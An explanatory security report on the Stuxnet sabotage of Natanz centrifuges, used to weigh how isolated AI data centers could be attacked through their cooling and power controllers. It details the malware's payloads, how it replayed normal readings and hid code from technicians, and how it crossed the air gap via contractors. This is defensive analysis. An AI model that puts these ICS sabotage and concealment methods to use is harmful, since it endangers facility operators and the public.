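# Stuxnet and the sabotage of isolated AI data centers through industrial controllers

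## The Natanz attack and the machinery of an AI data center

Stuxnet was malware that damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz, Iran, in the late 2000s. It altered the programs of the industrial controllers that ran the machines, while the staff in the control room saw normal readings. The malware reached the plant's control computers even though they had no connection to the internet.

Controllers of the same general kind as those Stuxnet attacked run the pumps, chillers and circuit breakers of data centers, including those where companies train AI models. Engineers class this equipment as operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical machinery rather than only handling data. Some security specialists now want the most sensitive AI sites to have an air gap, meaning no network connection between the protected systems and the outside. Natanz also had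 an air gap, so the attack there is relevant to these sites.

### Why Natanz was a target

Natural uranium is more than 99 percent uranium-238. Reactors and bombs both depend on the rarer uranium-235, and enrichment raises its share to a few percent for most power plants or around 90 percent for a weapon. The same machines can enrich uranium to either level, so other governments worry about any enrichment plant whose owner they distrust.

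A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas at very high speed in a thin rotor. The slightly heavier molecules containing uranium-238 drift toward the wall, leaving the gas near the middle a little richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so plants pipe many together into a cascade, a series of stages in which each stage passes its enriched gas forward and its depleted gas back. At Natanz a cascade had 164 centrifuges in 15 stages, according to *To Kill a Centrifuge*, a study of the malware and the plant by the control-system specialist Langner (2013).

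Iran's IR-1 centrifuge was a poor machine, derived from a European design from around 1970 that the Pakistani nuclear trafficker A. Q. Khan stole. By Langner's account, Iran never ran it reliably. Iran compensated by building centrifuges faster than they broke. Failed rotors were therefore common at Natanz, and a saboteur who broke some extra ones had a good chance of making the damage look like ordinary failure.

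An Iranian dissident group revealed Iran's secret nuclear sites at a press conference in Washington in August 2002. The journalist Kim Zetter (2026) describes what followed in *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency gained access the next February and found the program further along than they had expected. Iran suspended it in November 2004 for talks with the European Union. The talks stalled in August 2005, and Iran announced it would start enriching uranium at Natanz, where it had built two underground halls with room for 50,000 centrifuges. In Zetter's reading, the sabotage aimed to slow enrichment a little at a time, in a way engineers could not diagnose, until Iran returned to negotiations.

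### From deployment to public analysis

The attackers registered internet domains for Stuxnet's control servers in November 2005. Zetter reports that they tested the malware in the United States early in 2006, and that the results persuaded President George W. Bush to authorize the operation. A Dutch mole installed the malware on machines in Iran in the fall of 2007. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5* (2013) notes that Iran was then still setting up its first module of about 2,952 centrifuges, or 18 cascades.

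On November 15, 2007, somebody uploaded a copy of this early version to a public service that scans files for malware, but no antivirus company understood what it was. This version tampered with valves to disturb the gas pressure in the centrifuges. Later versions, which the attackers compiled in June 2009 and in March and April 2010, changed the speed of the rotors instead and spread much more aggressively.

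Stuxnet was discovered because it spread. On June 17, 2010, the security firm VirusBlokAda reported strange malware that spread through Windows shortcut files. By late September, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60 percent in Iran. The Iranians had spent years blaming their own workers or faulty equipment, according to New York Times reporting summarized by ProPublica. In November 2010, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that the malware had caused problems with enrichment but said Iran had resolved them, DefenceTalk reported.

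Researchers took longer to work out the code's purpose than to find it. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) explained in detail how it spread and rewrote controllers, but the summary still described the target only as a control system "likely in Iran," such as a gas pipeline or a power plant. The 2007 upload went unrecognized until 2013, when *Stuxnet 0.5* (McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues) identified it as the oldest known version. Langner's study followed that November. As recently as May 2026, Symantec confirmed that Fast16, malware from 2005, had fed false results to engineers simulating nuclear explosions, very probably in Iran.

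Researchers and journalists widely attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel. The most direct account came in June 2012 from the New York Times reporter David Sanger, who quoted unnamed officials of the Bush and Obama administrations. According to his account, summarized in Bekker (2012), the operation was codenamed Olympic Games and began under Bush. Neither government has formally acknowledged it. The Express Tribune reported that a Pentagon spokesman declined to discuss Sanger's article in detail, and CCDCOE's *Stuxnet (2010)*, part of a NATO-affiliated research center's cyber law toolkit, still notes the lack of any official statement from states. The attribution therefore rests on anonymous officials and circumstantial evidence, though few people in the field dispute it.

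### How a controller runs a machine

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small rugged computer that reads sensors and drives motors, valves or breakers. It repeats a loop, usually many times a second, in which it reads its inputs, runs its program and sets its outputs. The inputs and outputs are numbers in memory. In an example from McDonald and colleagues, one bit may turn a switch on or off. A 16-bit number may hold a temperature.

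The exhaust valves at Natanz are an example of this loop. Each enrichment stage had a pressure sensor and a valve. When the pressure rose past its setpoint, the value the controller tries to maintain, the PLC automatically opened the valve and let gas escape until the pressure returned to normal.

Staff monitor the plant from the operator display, a screen one level above the controllers that shows alarms and the readings the controllers send. An operator watching a hall full of centrifuges sees only colored dots and pressure values, and cannot tell from the screen alone if something between the equipment and the display is supplying wrong values. Plants accept this ordinary limitation of remote monitoring because nobody can stand next to every valve.

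The engineering workstation is the computer technicians use to write a controller's program and load it. It typically runs Windows and the controller maker's programming software. Once the program is loaded, the workstation can be removed and the controller will keep running for years. Falliere and colleagues point out that these computers often have no connection to the internet or even to the plant's internal network. Technicians also use the workstation to read a program back and check it, so an attacker who takes over the workstation can change both what goes into the controller and what the technician sees when looking for changes.

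Most plants add protection systems, which act only when a process goes wrong. These systems vary greatly in how much they depend on software. A separate protection is a device that stops equipment at a dangerous limit without relying on the controller that normally runs it; a spring-loaded relief valve is a simple example. The system that protected the cascades at Natanz was itself a set of programmable controllers, each in charge of up to six cascades, or 984 centrifuges, and the early version of Stuxnet attacked these controllers.

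Langner divides an attack of this type into three layers. Malware spreads through the IT layer of ordinary computers and networks, manipulates the process in the control layer, and does its damage in the physical layer of valves, drives and rotors. An attacker needs a weakness in every layer. At Natanz, the physical weakness was the centrifuges' fragile rotors. A data center has no centrifuges, so much of the question is which of its equipment, if any, has a comparable weakness.

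### Heat and electricity in an AI data center

An AI data center uses electricity for computation, and nearly all of that electricity becomes heat. *Transforming Future Data Center Operations and Management via Physical AI* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single rack, a cabinet of servers about the size of a wardrobe, can draw 50 to 100 kilowatts. That is the average draw of dozens of homes. The paper also cites a construction cost of $4.5 to 5 billion for a site with 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips.

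Chips packed this densely produce heat faster than air can carry it off, so many AI servers use direct-to-chip cooling, in which liquid flows through a metal plate pressed against the processor. A coolant distribution unit pumps the liquid around a loop of pipes and typically transfers the heat to a second loop, which carries the building's own water. Pumps move that water to the chillers, refrigeration machines that cool it and send it back. The chillers transfer the heat to cooling towers or to large outdoor radiators with fans, which release it to the air. Server parts without a liquid plate still need cold air, which air handlers supply using water from the same chiller plant.

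The utility delivers electricity to the edge of the site at high voltage, and transformers step it down. The power then enters the switchgear, the breakers and associated controls that route, connect and disconnect it. Protective relays monitor the circuits and signal a breaker to open when they detect an electrical fault. From the switchgear, power goes to the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries keep the servers running when the main supply fails, usually for the few minutes that backup generators need to start. Power distribution units then carry electricity to the racks, where a final series of converters reduces it to the low voltage that chips use.

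The two paths depend on each other. Pumps, fans and chillers need power, so an electrical failure soon becomes a cooling failure. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about the electrical side alone: an AI data center's reliability depends on how its converters, batteries, protection and transfer logic behave together, and the reliability of the individual parts is a poor guide to it.

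Controllers sit at almost every step. A coolant distribution unit normally has one to adjust its pumps, and a chiller has one to manage its compressor. The UPS and the generators have their own, and a modern protective relay is itself a small computer. Above these, PLCs often coordinate groups of machines, for instance by setting how many chillers run. The building management system (BMS) sits at the top and consists of the software and controllers that supervise cooling, ventilation and often the power equipment. Its operator display is much like the one at Natanz. Cisco's *Securing Data Center Gray Space* (2026) lists generators, substations, battery packs, switchgear, cooling and building management among the systems on a data center's operational network.

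Most of this control is simple. Cao and colleagues describe the usual arrangement as feedback around a setpoint, in which an air conditioning unit compares the hall's temperature with the desired value and corrects according to the size of the gap, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. The exhaust valves at Natanz worked on the same principle, with pressure instead of temperature.

### What counts as an isolated site

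An isolated AI site is a data center with no network connection to the outside. This has to be true of both the network that joins the servers and the one that joins the building's controllers, because an owner can isolate either without the other. People still bring spare parts, software updates and data into the site.

The best-developed proposal for isolating the servers is Security Level 5 (SL5). The term comes from the RAND Corporation's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which ranked defenses by the strength of the attacker they could withstand. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. SL5 is the top level, for a site that could plausibly hold off the most capable states. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is turning the idea into a standard with help from security staff at AI companies, including Anthropic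 and OpenAI. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), describes the opponent as the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure behind them.

The draft calls for an air-gapped network for developing, training and internally running the most capable models. The network may span several buildings if encrypted links join them. Inside it, more restricted enclaves hold the weights, and hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, so that a thief who got in could not extract a model in any reasonable time.

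These measures are still only planned. The Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft names no site that already meets SL5, and no well-known public account describes a fully air-gapped frontier training site, though secret ones may exist. An air gap would not guarantee security either. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists digital access to air-gapped networks among the ways to attack AI developers.

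The building's controls get much less attention. Thiergart and colleagues list availability, meaning that the systems keep working, as an objective. But how strictly an owner must build depends on whether the owner fears only theft or also sabotage, and how to isolate shared power, cooling and fire suppression remains an open question. Their draft also allows "Black Zones," areas in the same facility with no network path to the protected information. A room of chiller controllers could presumably qualify because it gives a thief no route to the weights, even though those controllers can cut off the cooling. NIST, the US standards agency, has published its own draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). The legal summary *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* describes that draft's scope as the computing environment.

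Data center operators are under commercial pressure to connect these controls. They have long restricted data exchange between IT and OT, or locked it down where they could. The Uptime Institute (2026), which advises the industry, considers that position no longer justifiable for many of them, because they need live readings on power and cooling to fit denser AI equipment into their buildings. A site could thus keep its servers fully air-gapped while a manufacturer monitors the chillers over the internet. The air gap may protect the model weights from theft, but it doesn't isolate the cooling system from saboteurs.

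### Four techniques to judge

If a data center's owner has isolated both networks, attackers face much the same obstacle as those at Natanz, who needed four techniques to get past it and do damage unnoticed.

The attackers had to get Stuxnet across the air gap at Natanz. It could spread on removable drives and in the project files that engineers exchange, and it carried everything it needed because nobody outside could control it once it arrived. The attackers also had to alter the controllers, which they did through the programming software on the engineering workstations.

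To hide its effects, the early version of Stuxnet recorded normal readings and replayed them in place of the current ones during the attack. Stuxnet also hid its changes to the controller's program from technicians who read the program back.

Finally, the attackers had to fit the attack to one plant. The early version searched the controller's project for equipment labels that matched the Natanz pattern, including the number of stages in a cascade and the maximum number of centrifuges in each stage. Every plant configures its PLCs differently, so Falliere and colleagues inferred that the attackers had obtained design documents and then built a copy of the control equipment to test their code.

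## What the code did to the centrifuges and how much damage followed

Stuxnet contained two separate payloads, the parts of the malware that carry out its purpose. The 2007 version attacked the Siemens S7-417, a large PLC that controlled the valves protecting the cascades. The 2009 and 2010 versions attacked the smaller Siemens S7-315, which set the speed of the rotors. Both payloads were meant to break rotors, but the attackers took much more care to limit and hide the damage from the first. This makes it hard for outsiders to work out how many centrifuges either payload destroyed.

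### Raising the pressure through the valves

Each centrifuge at Natanz had a vibration sensor and three fast valves on the thin pipes that brought gas in and took enriched and depleted gas out. When a rotor began to shake dangerously, the protection system closed that machine's valves within milliseconds. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, speed mattered because a crashing rotor turns its energy into heat and releases a pulse of hot gas, which can travel down the pipes and wreck other machines. With the valves shut, the rest of the cascade could keep running while staff replaced the broken centrifuge.

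When several centrifuges in one stage are isolated, the gas has fewer places to go and the pressure in the stage rises. According to Langner, Iran used exhaust valves to work around this problem. The valve payload was designed to cause it by isolating healthy centrifuges and keeping the exhaust valves from opening.

The code first had to recognize the plant. It searched for equipment labels that included module names from A21 to A28, a range that covers the A24, A26 and A28 mentioned in public descriptions of Natanz. McDonald and colleagues found that it then rated up to 18 cascades by their configuration and picked the six rated highest. Whenever a technician loaded a new program into the controller, the code repeated the identification in case the plant had changed.

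The code then waited for steady operation, which could take about 30 days. Every cascade had to have run for at least three days or be shut down. One cascade had to have run for more than 35 days, or all of them together for more than 297. Most pressure readings had to be in the expected range. Three to seven of a group of 21 valves also had to have opened in the previous two days. If most of these were exhaust valves, as Langner believes, the attackers were counting on some routine trouble at Natanz.

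The code then recorded 21 seconds of normal readings, to replay during the attack, and began closing valves. In each of the six cascades, it isolated 110 of the 164 centrifuges by closing 330 valves. It left open all 24 machines in the feed stage, where fresh gas enters. It isolated every machine in the two stages at each end, where the enriched and depleted gas leave, so gas kept flowing in but had almost no way out. In the remaining stages, it isolated 50 to 83 percent of the machines, starting from a randomly chosen one.

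The plant's own program, which would normally have reacted, was still running, but Stuxnet had cut it off from the equipment, so its commands had no effect. The attackers also had to get around the small pressure controllers, one per stage, that determined when an exhaust valve opened. Langner thinks, with some uncertainty, that the code changed the calibration of the pressure sensors so that these controllers treated every reading as normal.

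This phase ended when the pressure near the feed stage passed five times its expected value, or after about two hours at the latest. The code then opened nearly all of a separate group of about 25 valves for about three minutes, blocked further changes for seven, and went back to waiting. McDonald and colleagues thought these valves control the flow into and out of stages. The Langner Group, Langner's company, compared the first fifteen with footage of the Natanz control room and concluded that they release excess pressure into a separate collecting pipe. The Institute also places most of the group on that pipe. If the Langner Group and the Institute are right, the code finished by emptying the cascade, and the pressure would have been low again by the time the operators got their real readings back.

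The factor of five probably comes from the pressure at which uranium hexafluoride gas turns solid. The Institute estimates that the gas pressure at the rotor wall of an IR-1 is normally 20 to 30 torr (atmospheric pressure is 760) and that the gas solidifies at about 130 torr near room temperature. Five times the normal pressure is 100 to 150 torr, a range that includes that limit. A solid layer would stick unevenly to a rotor turning about a thousand times a second and throw it off balance. The rotor could then ruin its bearings or hit the casing.

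The number of machines one attack would break is less clear. The 54 centrifuges still connected to the gas were the most exposed, and in the Institute's worst case all of them, a third of the cascade, would fail. If the 24 in the feed stage survived, the loss would be up to 30, or about 18 percent. The isolated machines might also be damaged, because the gas trapped inside them keeps circulating and heats up. Nobody understands this effect well, since operators don't normally leave the valves shut for more than a few minutes.

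Analysts disagree about whether the attackers wanted losses on that scale. Langner points out that solidifying the gas would have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges per controller at once, and that Iranian engineers would have found the cause fairly easily. He thinks the code monitored the process so closely in order to stop before that happened, so that the extra stress would make rotors break early, perhaps weeks later during normal running. The Institute instead thinks the fivefold threshold was meant to damage or destroy rotors during the attack. Either reading fits the code, because the threshold is so close to the point at which the gas solidifies.

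### Changing the speed of the rotors

A frequency converter is a programmable power supply for an electric motor. The motor's speed follows the frequency of the current, so whoever controls the converter controls the speed. At Natanz, one S7-315 controlled the drives of all 164 centrifuges in a cascade. Frequency converters are common outside the nuclear industry. Falliere and colleagues mention their use in water systems and in the heating and ventilation of buildings.

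The speed payload checked for this model of PLC, a particular type of communications module, and at least 33 converters from two manufacturers, Vacon in Finland and Fararo Paya in Tehran. It had one set of instructions for each make and used the set that matched most of the converters.

After infecting a controller, the code read the messages coming from the converters and counted those that showed a frequency between 807 and 1,210 hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. It counted at most 60 messages a minute and waited until the count reached 2,299,104. The counter began at 1,187,136, so the first wait lasted about 13 days at the full rate. After each attack the counter restarted from zero, so later waits took about 27 days. When the count was complete, the code waited two more hours before attacking. Once one controller had finished waiting, the malware on the Windows computer that supervised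 it started the attack on the other S7-315s on the same network, so several cascades would change speed almost together.

The code alternated between two attacks, about a month apart. One raised the frequency to 1,410 Hz for 15 minutes. The other set it to 2 Hz and then back up to 1,064 Hz, which took 50 minutes in all. Langner gives the rotor speeds in revolutions per minute as 63,000 in normal operation, 84,600 at the high setting and 120 at the low one.

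The stress in a centrifuge's rotor wall grows with the square of the rotor's speed. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) note in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, a report for the Institute, that Iran often ran the IR-1 at about 1,007 Hz, below its nominal 1,064, to reduce breakage. Raising the speed from 1,007 to 1,410 Hz would nearly double the stress. The rotor wall would then move at 443 meters per second. They put the limit of the aluminum tube at about 440 to 450, so a rotor that reached this speed would probably fly apart.

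Slowing down is dangerous for a different reason. The IR-1 runs above several critical speeds at which its rotor vibrates strongly, and the rotor has to pass through them whenever it slows down or speeds up. Langner explains that it can break each time.

The rotors may not have reached the speeds set in the code, however. Albright and colleagues think the 15-minute attack ended before the rotors got to 1,410 Hz, although the speed they did reach may still have been enough to destroy them. In the 50-minute attack, the frequency may have fallen by less than 200 Hz, in which case the rotors would have crossed few critical speeds, if any. Langner also doubts that the first overspeed run broke most of the machines. He points out that the attackers planned a different attack for a month later, which would make little sense if they expected no rotors to be left.

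During each attack the code suspended the PLC's own program, including a routine that ran every tenth of a second and may have handled safe emergency shutdowns. According to Albright and colleagues, the code also turned off warnings and safety controls in the converters. But it left the cascade protection system alone. If a rotor broke, the valves around it still closed, the exhaust valves released the extra pressure, and the plant could still dump the gas from the whole cascade.

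Langner takes this restraint as more evidence that the attackers did not want a catastrophe, because they had already written code that could disable the protection system. The protection system ran on different controllers from the ones used in the speed attack, so it could limit the damage.

### Hiding the new code from technicians

Stuxnet hid its changes at the engineering workstation. The Siemens programming software there communicated with the controller through a separate library file, which contained the routines for reading, writing, listing and deleting pieces of the controller's program. Stuxnet renamed this file and put its own version in its place.

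The original library had 109 routines. The replacement passed 93 of them straight through to the renamed original, so nearly everything on the workstation worked as before. It intercepted the other 16. (The 2007 version intercepted only nine, according to the list in McDonald and colleagues.)

Falliere and colleagues describe how the malware hid its changes from technicians. If a technician asked for a list of the program's parts, the malware left its own parts off the list. If the technician asked for one of the hidden parts anyway, the workstation returned an error. The attackers had also inserted instructions at the beginning of some of the plant's original parts. When a technician opened one of these altered parts, the malware removed the inserted instructions from the displayed copy, so the technician saw only what the plant's engineers had written.

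If a technician loaded a new version of an altered part of the program, the library also added the malware's instructions before the new version reached the PLC. Reloading the program is an obvious repair for a misbehaving controller, but doing so from the same workstation would have infected the controller again.

This concealment depended on the infected workstation, because the malware could not hide the new code inside the PLC. Someone who connected an uninfected computer could have read the code, and comparing that computer's view of the controller with an infected one's would have exposed the difference. Langner adds that clean workstations could also have removed the code by reloading the controllers with only legitimate programs. The attackers had no remote command to do this, so they could not have called off the attack on a controller once they had infected it.

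The later versions also produced detectable traffic. Every five seconds, an infected monitoring computer requested data from the controllers that the plant's own program did not contain. Langner's laboratory noticed this traffic within hours in 2010. A former member of Iran's computer emergency team told Langner that the team had done no testing of its own that year.

### Why a simpler attack replaced the first one

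Langner considers the valve payload about ten times as complex as the speed payload, and he thinks the complexity was a weakness. A small oversight or a change at the plant could have made the attack do nothing, or crash the controller's program in a way that Iranian engineers would quickly notice. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades, which would have made the valve attack useless. The speed payload needed only the right controller, enough of the right converters, and motors running in the expected range.

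The speed attack was simpler but more likely to be discovered. It blocked the controller's program for up to an hour at a time, which an experienced engineer would eventually have noticed with ordinary diagnostic tools. Langner suggests that staff in the cascade hall could even have heard 164 rotors slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection. The later versions also spread more widely, which added to the risk of discovery.

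The attackers used the valve code first, and it was still in the later versions. Falliere and colleagues found that it could never start there because one function was missing, and they took it for unfinished work. Langner also wrongly assumed in 2010 that the attackers had begun with the simple attack and moved on to the complicated one.

The reason for the switch is uncertain. Langner speculates that the valve attack may have achieved nothing, that it may have been deadly by accident, or that somebody just wanted to try something new. His broader theory is that control of the operation passed from a small group of industrial control specialists to a larger organization that had a supply of Windows exploits and cared less about secrecy. Some people in that organization may even have seen an advantage in discovery, because it would show the world what the United States could do.

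McDonald and colleagues provide some evidence that a different team took over. The early version was built mainly on one software platform and the later ones on another, and the platforms differ enough to suggest different programmers. This doesn't show that the new team had different goals. McDonald and colleagues think the first attack had not fully met its goals, and the Institute thinks the attackers wanted to destroy more centrifuges than it could. This explanation needs fewer assumptions than Langner's, and it also explains why the later versions were less stealthy. If a cautious attack was doing too little damage, the attackers had good reason to accept a higher risk of detection.

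### What the inspectors recorded

The best public evidence of damage comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency's quarterly reports on how many cascades Iran had installed and how many were running. Albright and colleagues used these reports to track module A26, the second at Natanz, where most of the trouble occurred. Like the first module, it had 18 cascades. A cascade "under vacuum" in the table below usually had spinning rotors but no uranium going in.

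| Date | Cascades enriching | Under vacuum only | Disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| February 2010 | 6 | 1 (by subtraction) | 11 |

The 11 disconnected cascades had room for 1,804 centrifuges. Albright and colleagues concluded that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, which implied that they had broken. That is about six cascades' worth, and more than a tenth of the 8,692 centrifuges installed at the peak in November 2009.

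The agency's surveillance cameras recorded the removal. *Iran's Natanz nuclear facility recovered quickly from Stuxnet cyberattack* (Warrick, Washington Post, 2011) reported that inspectors saw workers carry out many crates of broken equipment, and that Iran dismantled more than 10 percent of its roughly 9,000 machines in six months. Hundreds of new machines arrived to replace them. This evidence makes it very likely that Iran removed around 1,000 centrifuges, but it does not show what broke them.

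Some of the 1,000 centrifuges would have broken anyway. Officials close to the agency told the Institute that up to 10 percent of the IR-1s could fail in a normal year. For 8,692 machines, that would be up to about 870 a year, or 435 in six months, so a loss of 1,000 is a little more than double that rate. If the 1,000 includes ordinary failures, the malware may have destroyed only 500 or 600. The true number could also be higher than 1,000, because Iran gave priority to the cascades that were enriching and may have replaced their broken machines too quickly for the quarterly reports to show it.

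The timing mostly fits the speed payload. The attackers finished the first version with that payload on June 22, 2009, and Falliere and colleagues traced its first known infection to the following day, at an organization with a presence in Iran. The malware then had to reach the plant and wait 13 days. A mass failure between November and late January fits this schedule well. The decline from 12 enriching cascades to 10 by August fits only if the malware reached Natanz very quickly, but Albright and colleagues think getting there may have taken months. Module A26 may already have had problems before the new version arrived.

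The centrifuges in A26 might instead have failed because Iran built them from poor parts or assembled them badly. Albright and colleagues take this possibility seriously, but it would not explain why the machines ran for so long before failing together. They also could not confirm part of their own theory, that Natanz used converters from Vacon or Fararo Paya, and the agency did not know which ones the plant used. If module A24 had other converters, that could explain why it showed no obvious damage.

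According to extracts from the Institute's February 2011 update in Seenthis' *#stuxnet files*, the unfinished valve code contained what looked like an exact copy of the Natanz cascade. This is strong evidence that the attackers designed Stuxnet for Natanz, but it doesn't show which controllers they infected. Langner says that no outsider knows how many they infected, and that in theory the problems of 2009 could have had a completely different cause.

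The evidence that the valve payload caused damage is much weaker. The Institute learned that up to 20 percent of centrifuges crashed when Natanz began operating, close to its estimate of 18 percent for a successful valve attack. It also found that Iran used more uranium than expected for its output during most of 2007 and again from late 2008 into 2009, perhaps because gas was escaping through the dump pipes. But according to Zetter, the malware reached Iran only in the fall of 2007, after much of the first period had passed. The Institute says that incompetent operation could explain the crashes, and it calls its conclusion preliminary.

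### How much the attack delayed Iran

Enrichment output did not fall when the centrifuges disappeared. Albright and colleagues report that production of low-enriched uranium, the kind used in most power plants, rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010 and then stayed near that level for months. Many critics consider this the best argument that Stuxnet hardly mattered.

The figures for module A26 weaken that argument. Six of its cascades were enriching in November, and six were in February. Most of the cascades that Iran disconnected in between seem to have been producing nothing already, so removing them could not reduce output. Iran lost machines it had expected to use later. The Institute for Science and International Security (2011) adds that the plant got more enriched uranium from each unit of feed after the attack than before. The institute suggests that the surviving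 machines were already the better ones, in which case the average improved because the weaker machines in the newer module had dropped out.

Output was also well below what the IR-1 was designed to achieve, so a rise in production does not rule out a loss compared with what Iran had planned. In August 2010 six cascades in A26 were still neither enriching nor under vacuum. In November Iran temporarily stopped all enrichment without giving a reason. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, raised the possibility that Stuxnet was responsible. Iran could have been repairing damage or clearing the malware from its computers.

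World Politics Review's *Stuxnet and Cyberpower in War* repeated a January 2011 New York Times report that the malware had significantly disrupted and delayed Iran's nuclear efforts. Langner estimates a setback of two years. He argues that destroying every operating centrifuge at once would not have delayed Iran longer, because in the summer of 2010 it was running about 4,000 and had another 5,000 ready to put into service. Pakistan lost 4,000 centrifuges in a 1981 earthquake and still built a bomb. In his view, the attackers did better by shortening the machines' lives and leaving Iran's engineers to doubt their own competence.

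The Institute's estimate of the effect was more modest, although its figure of 1,000 centrifuges is the one people usually cite for the damage. In its February 2011 update, the Institute wrote that the attack alarmed the Iranians, used up part of a limited supply of spare machines and delayed the plant's expansion. But according to Iran Times, which quoted the update, the Institute also wrote that Stuxnet did not even delay the buildup of low-enriched uranium. Iran had also shut down many cascades for months as a precaution, so some of the lost running time came from its own response to the failures. That response probably prevented further damage.

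Barzashka (2013) dissents most strongly, calling the evidence of damage "circumstantial and inconclusive" in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* She argues that the 2009 version was neither very effective nor well timed, and that Iran may even have benefited. Part of her reasoning, as Datamation summarizes it, is that Stuxnet exposed weaknesses Iran might otherwise have missed, and that Iran increased its nuclear potential while the rest of the world thought its program had been set back. The political scientist Jon Lindsay, quoted by the Cato Institute, says Stuxnet slowed enrichment temporarily at best. Cato adds that Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013.

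Much of this disagreement is about what to measure. Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium kept growing, so there is little sign of a delay by that measure. Measured by how many working centrifuges Iran had planned to have in 2010, there was very probably a delay of at least several months. Langner's estimate of two years is harder to support because it depends on how fast Iran would have expanded without the attack. Sanctions and unreliable machines were already slowing Iran down, and it may not have been in a hurry. Barzashka is right that the evidence is circumstantial, but her argument that Iran benefited also depends on what Iran would have done without the attack.

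The inspection reports can't establish how much of the damage Stuxnet caused, because they count cascades and kilograms of uranium. They don't show whether a rotor broke in an overspeed attack or because of a bad bearing, or whether a cascade had failed or Iran had switched it off as a precaution. To find out, an investigator would need Iran's maintenance records, with the time of each failure, and a list of the infected controllers.

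## Checking the ways in through contractors, laptops and removable media

The controllers at Natanz had no internet connection, but they depended on engineers who brought in new programs on laptops and USB sticks, and on contractors who installed and repaired equipment. Stuxnet came in with what these people carried. An isolated AI data center needs similar visits to keep its chillers and breakers working, so anyone assessing such a site has to find out what comes in, who brings it and whether anyone records it.

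### How Stuxnet moved between computers

The 2007 version spread only through project files. A project is a folder with everything an engineer needs to program a plant's controllers, including the program and the equipment labels. According to McDonald and colleagues, the malware added itself to Siemens projects on an infected computer and on any removable drive plugged into it. The next computer became infected when an engineer opened the project there, whether the files had arrived on a USB stick or by email. This was slow, but mostly control engineers open such files, and they eventually do so on the workstations that program the plant.

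The 2009 and 2010 versions also copied themselves directly onto removable drives. In 2010, viewing the drive's folder in Windows was enough to run the malware. On a local network, it spread through shared folders, flaws in Windows, and Siemens monitoring software whose database servers had a fixed password. Falliere and colleagues think the attackers meant the malware to spread through an organization's offices over the network, then travel by removable drive to a workstation that never touched an untrusted network.

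The attackers put some limits on Stuxnet's spread. It deleted itself from a USB stick after infecting three computers, and it skipped projects that nobody had used in the previous three and a half years. These limits were too loose to keep it inside the first organizations it infected, which exchanged files with many partners.

### What the infection logs recorded

Each time a later version of Stuxnet infected a computer, it added the time and the names of the computer and its network to a log, which it passed on with every copy. Falliere and colleagues used the logs in 3,280 samples to trace about 12,000 infections back to ten initial infections at five organizations with a presence in Iran. They did not name the organizations, but Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* (2014) did, after the antivirus company analyzed more than 2,000 files it had collected.

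| Company | Business | First infections |
|---|---|---|
| Foolad Technic | Automation for steel and power plants | June 2009, April 2010 |
| Behpajooh | Industrial automation | June 2009, March 2010, May 2010 |
| Neda Industrial Group | Automation for power, cement, oil and gas | July 2009 |
| Control-Gostar Jahed | Design and programming of control systems | July 2009 |
| Kalaye Electric (probable) | Centrifuge development and manufacture | May 2010, on three computers |

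The last identification is the least certain because the log contains only the name Kala, which could also refer to Kala Naft, another company under sanctions. Kaspersky thinks Kalaye Electric is more likely because it was the main manufacturer of the IR-1.

According to Ars Technica's *Stuxnet worm infected high profile targets before hitting Iran nukes*, the attackers probably chose these firms because they had some connection to Natanz as contractors and their employees could carry the malware in. The attackers may also have wanted the firms' files. Stuxnet collected information about the Siemens projects on infected computers, and Kaspersky points out that Foolad Technic would have had drawings and plans for many of Iran's largest industrial plants. The attackers infected the same Foolad Technic computer in both years.

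The worldwide outbreak also seems to have started with the contractors and not inside the Natanz plant. The infection at Behpajooh in March 2010 spread to another network a month later, probably that of Mobarakeh Steel, Iran's largest steelmaker, and from there to thousands of computers within two or three months. The March version accounts for 69 percent of the infections that Falliere and colleagues traced. Liam O Murchu, one of those colleagues, said that every sample Symantec had seen originated outside Natanz, according to cyberinfocts' *Iranian contractor named as Stuxnet* (2014).

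These logs can't show the last step into Natanz, because a copy that reached a workstation there and never left would not have ended up in an antivirus company's collection. The claim that the suppliers were the route into the plant is therefore an inference, but a good one. The malware could spread only over local networks and removable drives, so the attackers must have expected their target to be close to the companies they infected first.

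It is unclear how the attackers infected the suppliers. They could have used a USB stick at Foolad Technic, although Kaspersky thinks this is almost ruled out because the June 2009 version infected its first computer there only about 12 hours after it was built. The attackers could have sent the file electronically to someone in Iran who then put it on a stick. Falliere and colleagues also warn that wrong clocks or time zones could distort intervals like this one. They think somebody plugged the same USB stick into each of the three computers infected in May 2010.

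### Who carried the first version in

The supplier infections began in June 2009, so they cannot explain how the valve-closing version got into Natanz in 2007. The evidence on how it got in comes mostly from journalists' interviews with intelligence sources, and it has changed over time.

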